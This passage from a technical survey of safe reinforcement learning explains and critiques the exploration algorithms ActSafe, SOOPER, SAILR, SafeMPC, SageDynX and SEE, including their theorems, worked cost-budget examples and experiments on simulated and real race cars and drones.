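To test this, As and colleagues used versions of the three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, where the robot gets little or no guidance until it is close to its target. They compared ActSafe with a greedy variant that collects data only for the task's reward. ActSafe got much more reward on all three tasks and exceeded the budget only once, on the goal-reaching task.

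On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, greedy data collection failed, and so did random actions, even though they ignored the safety constraint. Only ActSafe and a method that added the model's uncertainty to the reward as a bonus learned a useful policy, and ActSafe, with its separate expansion phase, did better. These tasks show the value of seeking out uncertainty when rewards are rare, but not that the safe set was the obstacle, because a greedy agent also struggles with sparse rewards when it has no constraints. Vignola and colleagues later found that a different exploration rule learned faster than ActSafe on the pendulum.

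### The reward given up for safety

In both GP tasks, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the mean-only variant and OPAX. On the cart, it used none of its cost budget during exploration, so it was more cautious than the constraint required. In Safety Gym, its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's with the simple robot and moderately lower with the four-legged one. The penalty also sometimes reduced the reward after the switch from one simulator to another.

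Enforcing safety did not always slow learning. On the sparse cart-and-pole task, ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which kept ActSafe in a smaller part of the state space that happened to contain the rewards. OPAX spent part of its time learning about states that the constraint ruled out.

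## SOOPER: a pessimistic cost estimate that triggers a safe fallback policy

ActSafe has to certify a whole policy before an episode starts. SOOPER (Wendl et al., ICLR 2026) lets the agent start with a policy it cannot certify, because the agent can switch during the episode to a cautious fallback policy prepared beforehand. Before each action, the agent only has to check that the fallback policy could still finish the episode within budget.

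### Preparing the fallback policy

An engineer can train the fallback policy in a simulator or from data collected earlier. Using a simulator requires a limit on how far its predictions can be from the real next state. All dynamics functions within this limit are plausible at the start, and the fallback policy has to meet the budget under all of them. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR, which randomly varies the simulator's parameters and raises the cost wherever the varied simulators disagree about the next state. With logged data, the engineer fits a dynamics model and trains a policy inside it, penalizing the policy for going where data are sparse. Either way, the fallback policy is likely to be slow, like a car that takes a wide arc around the tyres.

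### Tracking the cost during an episode

Let $\hat\pi$ be the fallback policy and $\gamma$ a discount factor. For a proposed action $a$ in state $x$, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking this one action and then following the fallback policy:

$$Q_n(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(x_t,a_t) + \lambda\, s_n(x_t,a_t)\big)\right], \qquad x_0 = x,\; a_0 = a.$$

The trajectory follows the mean model, and the penalty $\lambda s_n$ is there to make the estimate too high rather than too low. Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost that the car has already incurred in this episode. The car executes the proposed action if

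$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(x_t, a_t) < d,$$

and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. A neural network learns $Q_n$ before the episode, so the check needs no planning, unlike a predictive safety filter.

Suppose the budget is 10, the car has already incurred a cost of 6, and later costs count in full. The policy proposes an action with a pessimistic cost estimate of 3.5. The sum is 9.5, so the car executes the action, which incurs no cost. The next proposed action would take the car closer to the tyres, and its estimate is 4.2. The sum is 10.2, so the car switches to the fallback policy.

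The agent switches early enough because it computes the estimate of 4.2 before taking the action, which it then rejects. The earlier estimate of 3.5 already included the cost of following the fallback policy from the car's present position. If the agent checked only after acting, even the fallback policy might by then exceed the cost limit.

The rejected action may not be dangerous. If 2.0 of the 4.2 is predicted cost and 2.2 is penalty, halving the error bars with more data will lower the estimate to 3.1. In a later episode the sum would then be 9.1, and the car could continue.

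### The penalty coefficient

The theory sets

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_w}.$$

The factor $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the maximum cost of one step and the upper limit on the kernel. The kernel's limit is included because the proofs use the same coefficient to compare both total cost and total uncertainty between two models. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the episode length in the return-gap inequality, since one wrong step can change all later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those later steps together count as much as 99 undiscounted steps.

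The factors $\beta_N$ and $1/\sigma_w$ have the same role as in the return-gap inequality. Here $\beta_N$ is the value for the last episode, which is the largest, so one coefficient works throughout training. The remaining factor, $1+\sqrt{d_x}$, comes from a more general lemma and is not needed for the return-gap inequality, so with four state coordinates the penalty is three times as large as necessary.

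With costs of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state coordinates, $\beta_N = 7.5$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the coefficient is about 22,000. An error bar of 0.00001 at every step would add 22 to the cost estimate, more than twice the budget in the example. As with CAP and ActSafe, a practical program needs a much smaller coefficient. Wendl and colleagues treat it as a setting and vary it in their experiments.

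### Does switching keep the expected cost within budget?

The proof goes through the episode step by step. Let $V(x)$ be the true expected cost of following the fallback policy from state $x$. If the model is calibrated, $Q_n$ is at least the true cost of the action followed by the fallback policy. So if the car passed the test at step $t-1$, then on average over the noise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{<t} + \gamma^t V(x_t)\big] \;\le\; c_{<t-1} + \gamma^{t-1} Q_n(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \;<\; d.$$

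The left-hand side is the expected total cost of switching at step $t$. If the first action fails the test, the fallback policy controls the whole episode, and its cost is within budget by assumption. If no action fails, the accumulated cost stays below $d$. Wendl and colleagues assume that the fallback policy, once called, stays in control until the end of the episode, and conclude that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode.

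This argument has a gap. The inequality averages over the noise, but the agent decides whether to switch after observing it. Suppose the budget is 10, the model is perfect, and a car's first action leads with equal probability to an icy patch or a dry road. On the ice, every policy incurs a cost of 18. On the dry road, the fallback policy incurs no cost. The estimate is therefore 9, so the car takes the action. If it lands on the ice, it switches to the fallback policy and incurs a cost of 18. If it lands on the dry road, it has incurred no cost so far, so it may take another action with a cost of 9. The expected cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 18 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 13.5$, which exceeds the budget.

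The car can overspend because it gets its whole budget back after a good outcome, even though the first action was acceptable only because the good outcome would offset the bad one. The proof works if the fallback policy can finish within the *remaining* budget from every state in which the agent might switch to it, not just on average. The previous test ensures this when there is no noise, but with Gaussian noise it is an extra assumption.

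The gap looks fixable. The agent could add up the extra cost of each action, compared with following the fallback policy straight away, and switch before the total exceeds the part of the budget that the fallback policy would have left unused from the start. In the example, the first action uses up 9 of the 10, so the agent would not take the second, and the expected cost would be 9. With an uncertain model, this rule would also need a lower bound on the fallback policy's cost.

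The published assumption about the fallback policy does not solve this problem. It requires the policy to meet the budget from the usual starting states, and to have an expected cost no higher than the best safe policy's in *every* state. The second requirement is demanding, because a fallback policy trained only on slow arcs may react badly when the car is already heading for a gap between two tyres at 3 m/s, while a policy trained to drive through the gap would get through cleanly. But it still allows the fallback policy to have a high expected cost wherever the best safe policy would too, as on the ice.

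The switching test doesn't use the second requirement. If the fallback policy copes badly with high speed, its estimated cost rises as the car speeds up, so the agent switches sooner and loses reward. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy that always lets the agent switch to the fallback and stay within the cost limit, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

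### Planning in a problem that ends at the switch

An earlier algorithm, SAILR, also ends an episode when a backup policy steps in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced it for learning without a dynamics model. SAILR compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of the backup policy's action, and runs the backup policy if the difference is above a threshold. In the training data, the episode ends there with a reward of $-1$, so an ordinary learning algorithm that doesn't handle constraints learns to avoid interventions. The backup policy has to be safe from the starting states, but not from every state.

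SAILR's guarantee covers the final policy, even after someone removes the intervention mechanism. If the learning algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result in this modified problem, the final policy's probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ above the backup policy's, and its reward is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

below that of the best safe policy. Here $P$ is the probability that the mechanism would interrupt the best safe policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and the bound says nothing once $P$ reaches one half. Wendl and colleagues object that there are no formal conditions under which $P$ shrinks as the agent learns.

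SOOPER trains its policy inside the dynamics model, and a simulated episode ends wherever the car would switch to the fallback policy. The agent then receives the reward that the fallback policy would earn from that point on, estimated under the least favourable plausible model. Suppose a fast approach earns 4 before the switch and the fallback policy would earn 5 more, for a total of 9. A slightly slower approach that avoids the switch might earn 12, so the agent learns to slow down without anyone having to set a penalty.

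The switching rule enforces safety whatever policy the agent proposes, so the optimisation no longer needs a constraint. In simulation, a reckless policy's episode ends early and receives the fallback policy's modest reward. The agent can therefore use a standard algorithm for maximising reward. If the dynamics are accurate, a policy's return in the simulated problem is at most what it and the fallback policy earn together on the real car.

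### How the uncertainty bonus makes the safe region grow

An agent that only maximised this reward could stall in the same way as the greedy agent in the ActSafe example, which always drove the wide arc for a reward of 10 and never tried the slow pass close to the tyres for 7. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\pi_n \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu_n}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\tilde{r}(x_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\, s_n(x_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

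where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward in the simulated problem. If the uncertainty near the tyres is worth a bonus of 4, the slow pass scores 11 and the agent drives it. The new data reduce the error bars there. This lowers the bonus, so the agent loses interest in the slow pass, and it also lowers the penalty in $Q_n$, so the car can go further before it has to switch. The fast pass, worth 15, may then become possible.

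A switch also produces useful data. The estimate depends on the uncertainty along the fallback policy's route from the car's current position. After the switch, the car follows the fallback policy from that position and records what happens.

The bonus has two weights, one for exploration and one for expansion. The exploration weight makes the agent optimistic about reward, as in the method of Curi and colleagues. The expansion weight compensates for reward lost to unnecessary switches. In the theory, the expansion weight grows with $\lambda^3$, which is about $10^{13}$ for the numbers above. Such a bonus would outweigh any task reward until the error bars were close to zero, and the agent would explore much as ActSafe does in its expansion phase. SOOPER can learn its task from the start only because the program uses smaller weights. Vignola and colleagues, whose own algorithm replaces the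 bonus with a constraint, criticise methods that use a bonus for needing careful tuning.

### A guarantee about every episode

The main theorem bounds the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*, f^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n, f^*)\big) \le O\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

Here $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of policy and fallback policy that the car runs. $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain, capitalized because $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The subscript of $\Gamma$ is the number of observations, and in the analysis episode $n$ lasts a number of steps proportional to $\log n$.

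Suppose the best safe policy earns a reward of 15 per episode. One agent earns nothing for 60 episodes while it explores, then earns 15 in each of the next 40. Another starts at 10 and improves steadily to 15 over the same 100 episodes. Both satisfy the same guarantee about the final policy, because both end at 15, but their cumulative regrets are 900 and about 250. This difference matters for a robot that has to do useful work while it learns. DOPE already had a guarantee on cumulative regret for finitely many states, and SOOPER's theorem extends it to continuous states.

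The average regret $R(N)/N$ goes to zero only if $\Gamma^{7/2}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$, which roughly means that the information gain must grow more slowly than the seventh root of the number of observations. For their bound on the final policy, Vignola and colleagues only need it to grow more slowly than the cube root. Smooth kernels such as the squared exponential meet both conditions, but rougher ones may not. Even if the average regret goes to zero, the last policy isn't guaranteed to be good, only most policies eventually.

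The regret proof needs a stronger condition than the expected-cost constraint. The best safe policy may exceed the budget on an unlucky run, as long as its average stays within it. SOOPER would interrupt such a run even with a perfect model, so the loss of reward would never disappear. The proof therefore assumes that the sum the agent tests stays below the budget by a positive margin after every possible history. It also relies on the safety theorem, because it assumes that no policy run under the switching rule can get more reward than the best safe policy.

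### The experiments with mismatched simulators

Wendl and colleagues' implementation follows the algorithm closely, but it uses an ensemble of neural networks in place of a calibrated model and also learns the reward and cost functions. They also measured total cost without discounting, whereas the theorem bounds the discounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 would count for only 5% of its undiscounted cost in the theorem.

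In five simulated tasks, they trained a fallback policy under one version of the dynamics and continued learning under another:

| Task | What the agent must avoid | What differed between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Leaving part of the track | Pole length, motor strength |
| Two-legged walker | High joint speeds | Torso length, motor strength |
| Humanoid | Extreme joint positions | Friction, strength of the hip motors |
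| Point robot seeking a goal | Hazard zones, fragile vases | Strength of its two actuators |
| Race car | Collisions, leaving the arena | First version ignored how the wheels interact with the ground |

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard constrained methods, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which do not guarantee safety during learning. CRPO lowers cost when the policy is over budget and raises reward otherwise. The primal-dual method adjusts a penalty weight on cost until the policy meets the budget. All methods started from the same policy, and each was run with five random seeds.

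SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it ended up improving on the starting policy about as much as, or more than, every other method that stayed within budget. This is good evidence that the switching rule works when the fallback policy is cautious enough. The gap in the proof would matter most in tasks where noise occasionally leads to a state with high unavoidable costs.

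Wendl and colleagues also trained the fallback policy without any new interaction, using 2 million recorded transitions from a goal-reaching task, equivalent to 2,000 episodes of standard length. SOOPER then stayed within budget and got more reward than the other methods. They also tested a camera-based version of the cart-and-pole task, in which the policy received three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. An encoder trained beforehand under different dynamics compressed the images, and SOOPER learned its dynamics model from the compressed versions. Its reward was close to optimal, and Wendl and colleagues report that it was the only method to meet the constraint throughout.

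### The race car

For the real car, the fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator. The cost of hitting one of the three tyres was the car's kinetic energy at impact, and each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and the average measured cost stayed within budget throughout.

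They then trained a new fallback policy on real data instead of in the simulator. The data was a recording of the simulator-trained policy driving the car for 25,000 steps, or roughly ten minutes. Starting from the new policy, SOOPER again improved while staying within budget. Making the recording still required a policy safe enough to drive the real car, and that policy came from the simulator.

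These results show that the method can cope with delays and imperfect simulation on a fast physical system. They are weaker evidence about the expected cost than the simulated tests, which used batches of 128 trajectories, because a policy that crashes rarely but badly could easily look safe in five training runs on hardware.

### How much pessimism does SOOPER need?

On the cart-and-pole task, Wendl and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Higher values kept the cost within budget more reliably and reduced the reward only slightly, so a high $\lambda$ is a reasonable choice for this task. However, the experiment doesn't show how to choose $\lambda$ for a new system.

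On a harder goal-reaching task, they also tested three fallback policies with different levels of pessimism, each prepared for a simulator with a different amount of error. The more cautious policies started with less reward, but SOOPER stayed within budget with all three and reached about the same final performance. When they added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest action, SOOPER stayed safe on all five tasks, even though the fallback policies had trained without disturbances and the noise no longer matched the theorem's assumption.

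Two other tests separate the effects of the switching rule and the early endings. Without early endings in simulation, the agent kept incurring high costs on the cart-and-pole and race-car tasks, because it got no signal that its actions would trigger the fallback policy. When the early endings were included, it called the fallback policy less and less as training went on. A variant that kept the switching rule but trained its policy with CRPO was also safe, though it learned more slowly and ended with less reward.

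The fallback policy also helps as a starting point for learning. In one task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find, and used a policy trained on the larger goal as the fallback. SOOPER learned faster than SAILR with a hand-written backup policy that only braked, although both began with the same trained policy. When the agent had to learn its own policy from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from the trained policy it starts from.

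## Planning that is safe for every plausible model, without resets

SOOPER limits the average cost of an episode, and someone returns the car to the start after each episode. An underwater vehicle can't be reset in the middle of a mission, so it has to learn from one continuous trajectory, and a single bad state may end the learning permanently. The natural requirement is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a state constraint holds at every step of the run.

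Without resets, every action must also leave the agent a safe way to continue, whichever plausible model is true. The usual solution is to start from a small region where a known controller works, and to make sure the agent can always stay there or get back.

### A region the system never leaves

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as stability. For example, a pendulum balanced upright must always be able to return to its balance point. The test for stability uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If one step of the policy lowers $v$ in every state with $v(x) \le c$ except the rest point, the system never leaves this region and eventually comes to rest.

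The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it uses the largest value that $v$ could take there. It also checks only the points of a grid, which requires an extra margin:

$$v(\mu_n(x,\pi(x))) + L_v \beta_n \sigma_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_\Delta \tau.$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the sum of the error bars of all state coordinates, $L_v$ bounds how fast $v$ can change, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and $L_\Delta$ bounds how fast the change in $v$ can vary between grid points. With $L_\Delta = 3$ and $\tau = 0.01$, one step must lower $v$ by more than 0.03. Close to the rest point, $v$ is less than 0.03, so the initial policy has to cover this neighbourhood.

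The agent may try any action whose worst-case next state is still in the region, because the policy can bring it back from there. Among these actions, it picks the one with the most uncertain outcome. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this never takes the system out of the true stable region. They also prove that after finitely many measurements, the agent certifies everything an oracle could certify if it knew, to within a small error, the outcomes inside the safe set. However, the analysis assumes that the agent can bring the system to any state in the region, which is difficult when the dynamics are unknown.

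They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, using a prior model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. They fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. This value makes each test reliable on its own, but the safety theorem requires all the confidence bounds to hold at once.

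### A plan that always leads back

A race car should not settle at a rest point, so stability is the wrong goal for it. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the car can return to a safe region. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, plans like a predictive safety filter, but the plan must satisfy the constraints and reach the terminal set under every plausible model. For the car, the terminal set could be the states in which it drives slowly in the middle of the lane.

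SafeMPC encloses all the states the car could reach in a sequence of ellipsoids. With a single state coordinate, the half-width $\rho_k$ of the ellipsoid after $k$ steps follows

$$\rho_{k+1} = |A|\,\rho_k + \beta_n \sigma_n + L_g\,\rho_k + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\nabla h}\,\rho_k^2.$$

The factor $A$ is the slope of a prior physics model, $L_{\nabla h}$ bounds how fast that slope can change, and $L_g$ bounds how fast the unknown part of the dynamics can change. UPSi calculates its tubes similarly, but without the term $\beta_n \sigma_n$.

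The ellipsoids can grow quickly. With $A = 1$, $\beta_n\sigma_n = 0.01$, $L_g = 0.1$ and $L_{\nabla h} = 0$, the half-width is 0.16 after ten steps, 0.57 after twenty and 1.65 after thirty. Without the term $L_g\rho_k$, it would be only 0.30 after thirty steps. SafeMPC needs that term because it uses a worst-case bound on how the model's prediction varies inside the ellipsoid, not the actual variation.

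*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) added a second trajectory to the plan, starting with the same action as the first. The planner optimizes one trajectory for performance, using a rough estimate of uncertainty, and uses the other to prove that the car can still get back.

### Safe under every model, informative under one

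SafeMPC keeps the system safe but doesn't guarantee that it learns enough to perform well. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that their method does both without resetting the system.

Like Frauenknecht and colleagues, they assume that the noise never exceeds a known bound, here called $\bar\eta$. As in ActSafe, a model that earlier data excluded stays excluded from $\mathcal{F}_n$. Let $w_n(x,a) = 2\beta_n\sigma_n(x,a)$ be the width of the plausible band in the least certain coordinate, $\mathcal{S}$ the allowed states, and $\mathcal{T}_n$ the safe set, which has the same role as a filter's terminal set. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ over the next $H$ steps that meets two conditions:

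- **Safety.** For *every* model in $\mathcal{F}_n$ and all possible noise, the system stays in $\mathcal{S}$, uses only allowed actions and ends in $\mathcal{T}_n$.
- **Information.** For *at least one* model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, the system reaches a state and action where $w_n$ is at least $\epsilon_d$.

Suppose the agent has little data about how the race car corners at speed. Under one plausible model the tyres grip well, and a certain sequence of commands takes the car through a bend at 3 m/s. Under another the car slides and slows down. The agent may run the sequence if, under both models, the car stays on the track and can return to slow driving. The agent can therefore choose the sequence for the possible 3 m/s, since safety doesn't depend on reaching that speed. If no policy meets both conditions, exploration ends.

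### Why missing the target still yields data

The car may never reach 3 m/s, because the model that predicted this speed may be wrong. But a model that is accurate everywhere along the car's real path would also have predicted that path accurately. So if the car misses its target by a lot, it must have passed through a state where the model was uncertain and collected data there. If it misses by only a little, it ends up close to the uncertain state it was aiming for.

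To make this precise, suppose that the uncertainty is below $\epsilon_c$ everywhere on the real path. Let $D_h$ be the distance between the real and the planned state after $h$ steps. Under the policy, the true dynamics multiply a distance by at most $L$ per step, and the uncertainty changes by at most $L_w$ per unit of distance. The uncertainty at the planned state is then at most $\epsilon_c + L_w D_h$, so

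$$D_{h+1} \le L D_h + (\epsilon_c + L_w D_h) + \bar\eta = (L + L_w) D_h + \epsilon_c + \bar\eta.$$

Both paths start at the same state, so $D_h$ is at most $(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)$ times the sum of $(L+L_w)^k$ for $k$ from 0 to $h-1$. The agent therefore sets its target at

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w(\epsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

At the step where the plan reaches an uncertainty of $\epsilon_d$, the real car is so close that its own uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_c$. This contradicts the assumption, so every run yields at least one measurement with uncertainty of $\epsilon_c$ or more. (The main text of the paper prints a smaller sum, with $L$ in place of $L+L_w$, but the proof needs this one.)

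The agent may have to aim for a much higher uncertainty than it is guaranteed to find. With $L = 1$, $L_w = 0.1$, $\epsilon_c = 0.01$, $\bar\eta = 0.001$ and 31 steps, it must aim for 0.21 to be sure of measuring somewhere with an uncertainty of 0.01.

### What the exploration theorem guarantees

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The true dynamics have a known norm bound $B$.
- The dynamics, the uncertainty and the policies change at a limited rate.
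- The agent starts in a known safe set that never shrinks. One controller keeps the system inside it under every plausible model, and the agent can steer between any two of its states within a fixed number of steps.
- The product $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, where $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system then satisfies its constraints at every time step, and exploration ends after at most $n^*$ model updates, where $n^*$ is the largest whole number with

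$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{8H}{\epsilon_c^2 \ln(1 + H/\sigma_w^2)}.$$

At that point the agent can certify every policy that is truly safe by a margin of $\epsilon$ on all limits, if a continuous chain of such policies connects it to one the agent has already certified. The agent may need a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting state.

The bound on the number of updates is large, though far smaller than in ActSafe's theorem. With the numbers above, noise of standard deviation 0.001, $\beta = 7.5$ and an information gain of only 10, it is about 81 million updates. At 31 steps per update and 0.06 seconds per step, this is almost five years of driving.

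The margin $\epsilon$ is a bigger problem, because it has to cover model errors that grow over the whole plan. If all coordinates are in metres, the same numbers give a margin of about 150 m. Even if $\epsilon_c$ were almost zero, noise of one millimetre would still require a margin of about 14 m. That is more than half the width of the track in the racing simulation, so the guarantee would cover no policy.

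This growth depends on $L$. If the policy steers the car back towards its planned path, so that $L = 0.8$, errors decay and the margin falls to about 0.8 m. Prajapat and colleagues note that their bounds grow exponentially with the horizon when $L$ exceeds 1.

### Safe behaviour that no safe learner can find

A car is driving towards a ditch with a ramp in front of it. The car is safe if it stops before the ramp, or if it takes the ramp at 10 m/s and clears the ditch. At any speed in between, it falls in. No chain of safe policies connects the two safe behaviours, just as none connected the two routes around the tyre in the ActSafe example.

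The agent can't learn how the car flies by trying gradually faster jumps. Suppose its data fit two worlds, one in which the car clears the ditch at 10 m/s and one in which it falls just short. If the two worlds behave the same in everything the car can safely try, the agent can't tell them apart by driving safely. An algorithm that never crashes in either world must therefore avoid the jump in both. Better planning would not help either, so Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to connected policies.

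If prior knowledge in the kernel or a physics model makes it possible to predict the flight accurately from road data, the agent can rule out the second world and certify the jump directly, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Without resets, the agent can reach fewer states. Suppose the car could roll down a high kerb into an empty yard but could not climb back. The yard is safe, but a plan that ends there doesn't return to the safe set, so the agent rejects it. The agent could add the yard to its safe set only if it could also drive back to the road, because the theorem requires a route between any two states in the set. With resets, the car could explore the yard and someone could carry it back.

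### Learning only what the task needs

Exploring everything that is safely reachable wastes time if the task needs only part of it. Prajapat and colleagues propose a second algorithm, SageDynX, which compares two estimates of reward. The optimistic estimate is the highest reward any policy could earn under any plausible model in which that policy is safe. The pessimistic estimate is a lower bound on the reward of the best policy that is safe under every plausible model. If the two are close, more data could improve the reward only slightly, so the agent stops exploring and uses the policy from the pessimistic estimate.

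Otherwise the agent plans towards an uncertain state that matters for the task, for example one close to the optimistic path. After collecting an informative measurement, it updates the model and plans again from its current state. It always has a plan that leads back to the safe set, but it rarely has to follow that plan to the end.

The pessimistic estimate is the reward under the mean model minus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. As printed, the penalty multiplies the uncertainty at step $i$ by $L^i$, which gives later errors more weight when $L > 1$. Earlier errors should have the larger factors because they have more time to grow. Reversing the order of the factors corrects the bound and appears to change only the constants in the theorem.

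The theorem for SageDynX adds the assumption that the model is already accurate to within $\epsilon_c$ inside the safe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner then always finds a solution, the system always satisfies its constraints, and exploration ends within the same $n^*$ updates. The final policy's expected reward over the planning horizon is at most $K\epsilon$ below that of the best connected policy with margin $\epsilon$, for some constant $K$. Unlike SOOPER's theorem, this one doesn't bound the reward lost during learning, and its guarantee doesn't cover rewards beyond the horizon.

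Prajapat and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs a minimum amount of data. For the squared exponential kernel with $d_x$ state coordinates, this minimum grows like $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{d_x/2}$, while SageDynX needs at most about $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2d_x}$. They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with four coordinates and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the logarithmic terms differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

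### How the program computes the worst case

The program draws a few complete dynamics functions at random, instead of checking every function in $\mathcal{F}_n$, and looks for one sequence of actions that keeps the system safe under all the sampled functions and brings it back to the safe set. It uses 50 functions for a pendulum and 15 each for a drone and a car. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) provides the theory for covering the reachable states with such samples.

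That theory requires constraint tightening, here keeping the sampled trajectories some distance from the limits to allow for models that weren't sampled. Prajapat and colleagues left this out and instead chose the number of samples so that the approximation looked good, so the safety theorem doesn't cover the program they ran. They also planned fixed sequences of actions rather than policies that react to deviations, although reacting could keep the predicted trajectories closer together.

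In return, planning is fast. Computing one action sequence for the simulated car took $32.0 \pm 7.7$ milliseconds on a 2.3 GHz laptop processor with a graphics card, within the car's 60-millisecond time step. The real race car of Wendl and colleagues needs a new command every 17 milliseconds, so this planner would take about twice as long as that allows.

### Racing and drone simulations

The simulated drone had six state coordinates and two propellers, and it had to trace a heart shape in a constant wind. The car had four state coordinates and had to follow an elliptical track by controlling its steering and acceleration. Both planned 31 steps ahead. Prajapat and colleagues ran each task with ten random seeds and measured regret as the cumulative distance from an agent that knew the exact dynamics.

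| | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.06 s |
| Unknown dynamics modelled with | 21 features | 9 features |
| Sampled models per plan | 15 | 15 |
| New measurement | every second step | every step |
| Exploration phase of the two-stage baseline | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Constraint violations by SageDynX | none | none |

SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either baseline on both tasks. One baseline never updated its model beyond the initial data. The other explored first and pursued the task afterwards, much like ActSafe but without resets. SageDynX deviated from the best path at first and then followed it closely.

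The comparison supports exploring during the task, but its setup favours SageDynX. The two-stage baseline explores for hundreds of steps before it starts the task, and all the regret from this phase counts. Prajapat and colleagues describe that phase as random exploration when they explain the baseline's high regret, so a better exploration phase might have narrowed the gap.

Both tasks were also easier than learning an arbitrary function. The car had to learn only the weights of nine given features, so driving in one part of the track could quickly improve its predictions elsewhere. The pendulum experiment instead used a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, and SageDynX again had much lower regret than the baseline that never learned. All three systems were simulated.

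### When exploration can go no further

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the point at which safe exploration has to stop. Its model gives each state-action pair a set of possible next states. A feasible zone is a set of pairs that satisfy the constraints and can lead only to states that also have a pair in the zone. A better model allows a larger zone, which provides more data for improving the model.

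Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, by working out how soon each state and action could lead to a violation in the worst case.
2. It collects data on every state and action in the zone and removes every next state that the data rule out.

The second step also improves the model outside the zone, because the dynamics can change only at a limited rate $L$. Suppose $L = 2$ and the agent has observed that some input leads to the state 0. An input 0.5 away must then lead to a state within 1 of 0, so the agent can rule out 1.4. Yang and colleagues prove that without some continuity assumption, data from inside the zone could never enlarge the zone.

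They also prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. With finitely many states and actions, both stop changing after finitely many rounds, reaching an equilibrium. The final zone may still be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge could use. It may also miss zones disconnected from the first one, unless someone restarts the agent there.

Finding every next state that the data rule out is computationally intractable in general, so the program compares inputs only in pairs. Even this takes up to $N^3M^3$ operations for $N$ state-action pairs with at most $M$ possible next states each. In three small simulations it had no violations, but the share of the ideal zone that it found varied widely:

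| Task | State-action pairs | Rounds | Share of the ideal zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point pushed along a line) | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

The result depends heavily on knowing $L$. For the double integrator, the true value is 1.73. SEE found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1% of it with an estimate of 2.00. Overestimating $L$ keeps the agent safe but can stop exploration almost immediately. Underestimating it could remove the real next state from the model.

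The theory covers only deterministic dynamics, where the agent needs to observe an action's outcome only once to know it. With noise, the same action can lead to different next states, so the agent could not narrow the possible outcomes to a single state. Yang and colleagues also let the agent begin each run in any state they choose, so SEE does not solve learning without resets. Prajapat and colleagues allow bounded noise and a single trajectory, but their margin $\epsilon$ can't shrink below a multiple of the noise bound.

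## How many sampled models can stand in for all plausible ones

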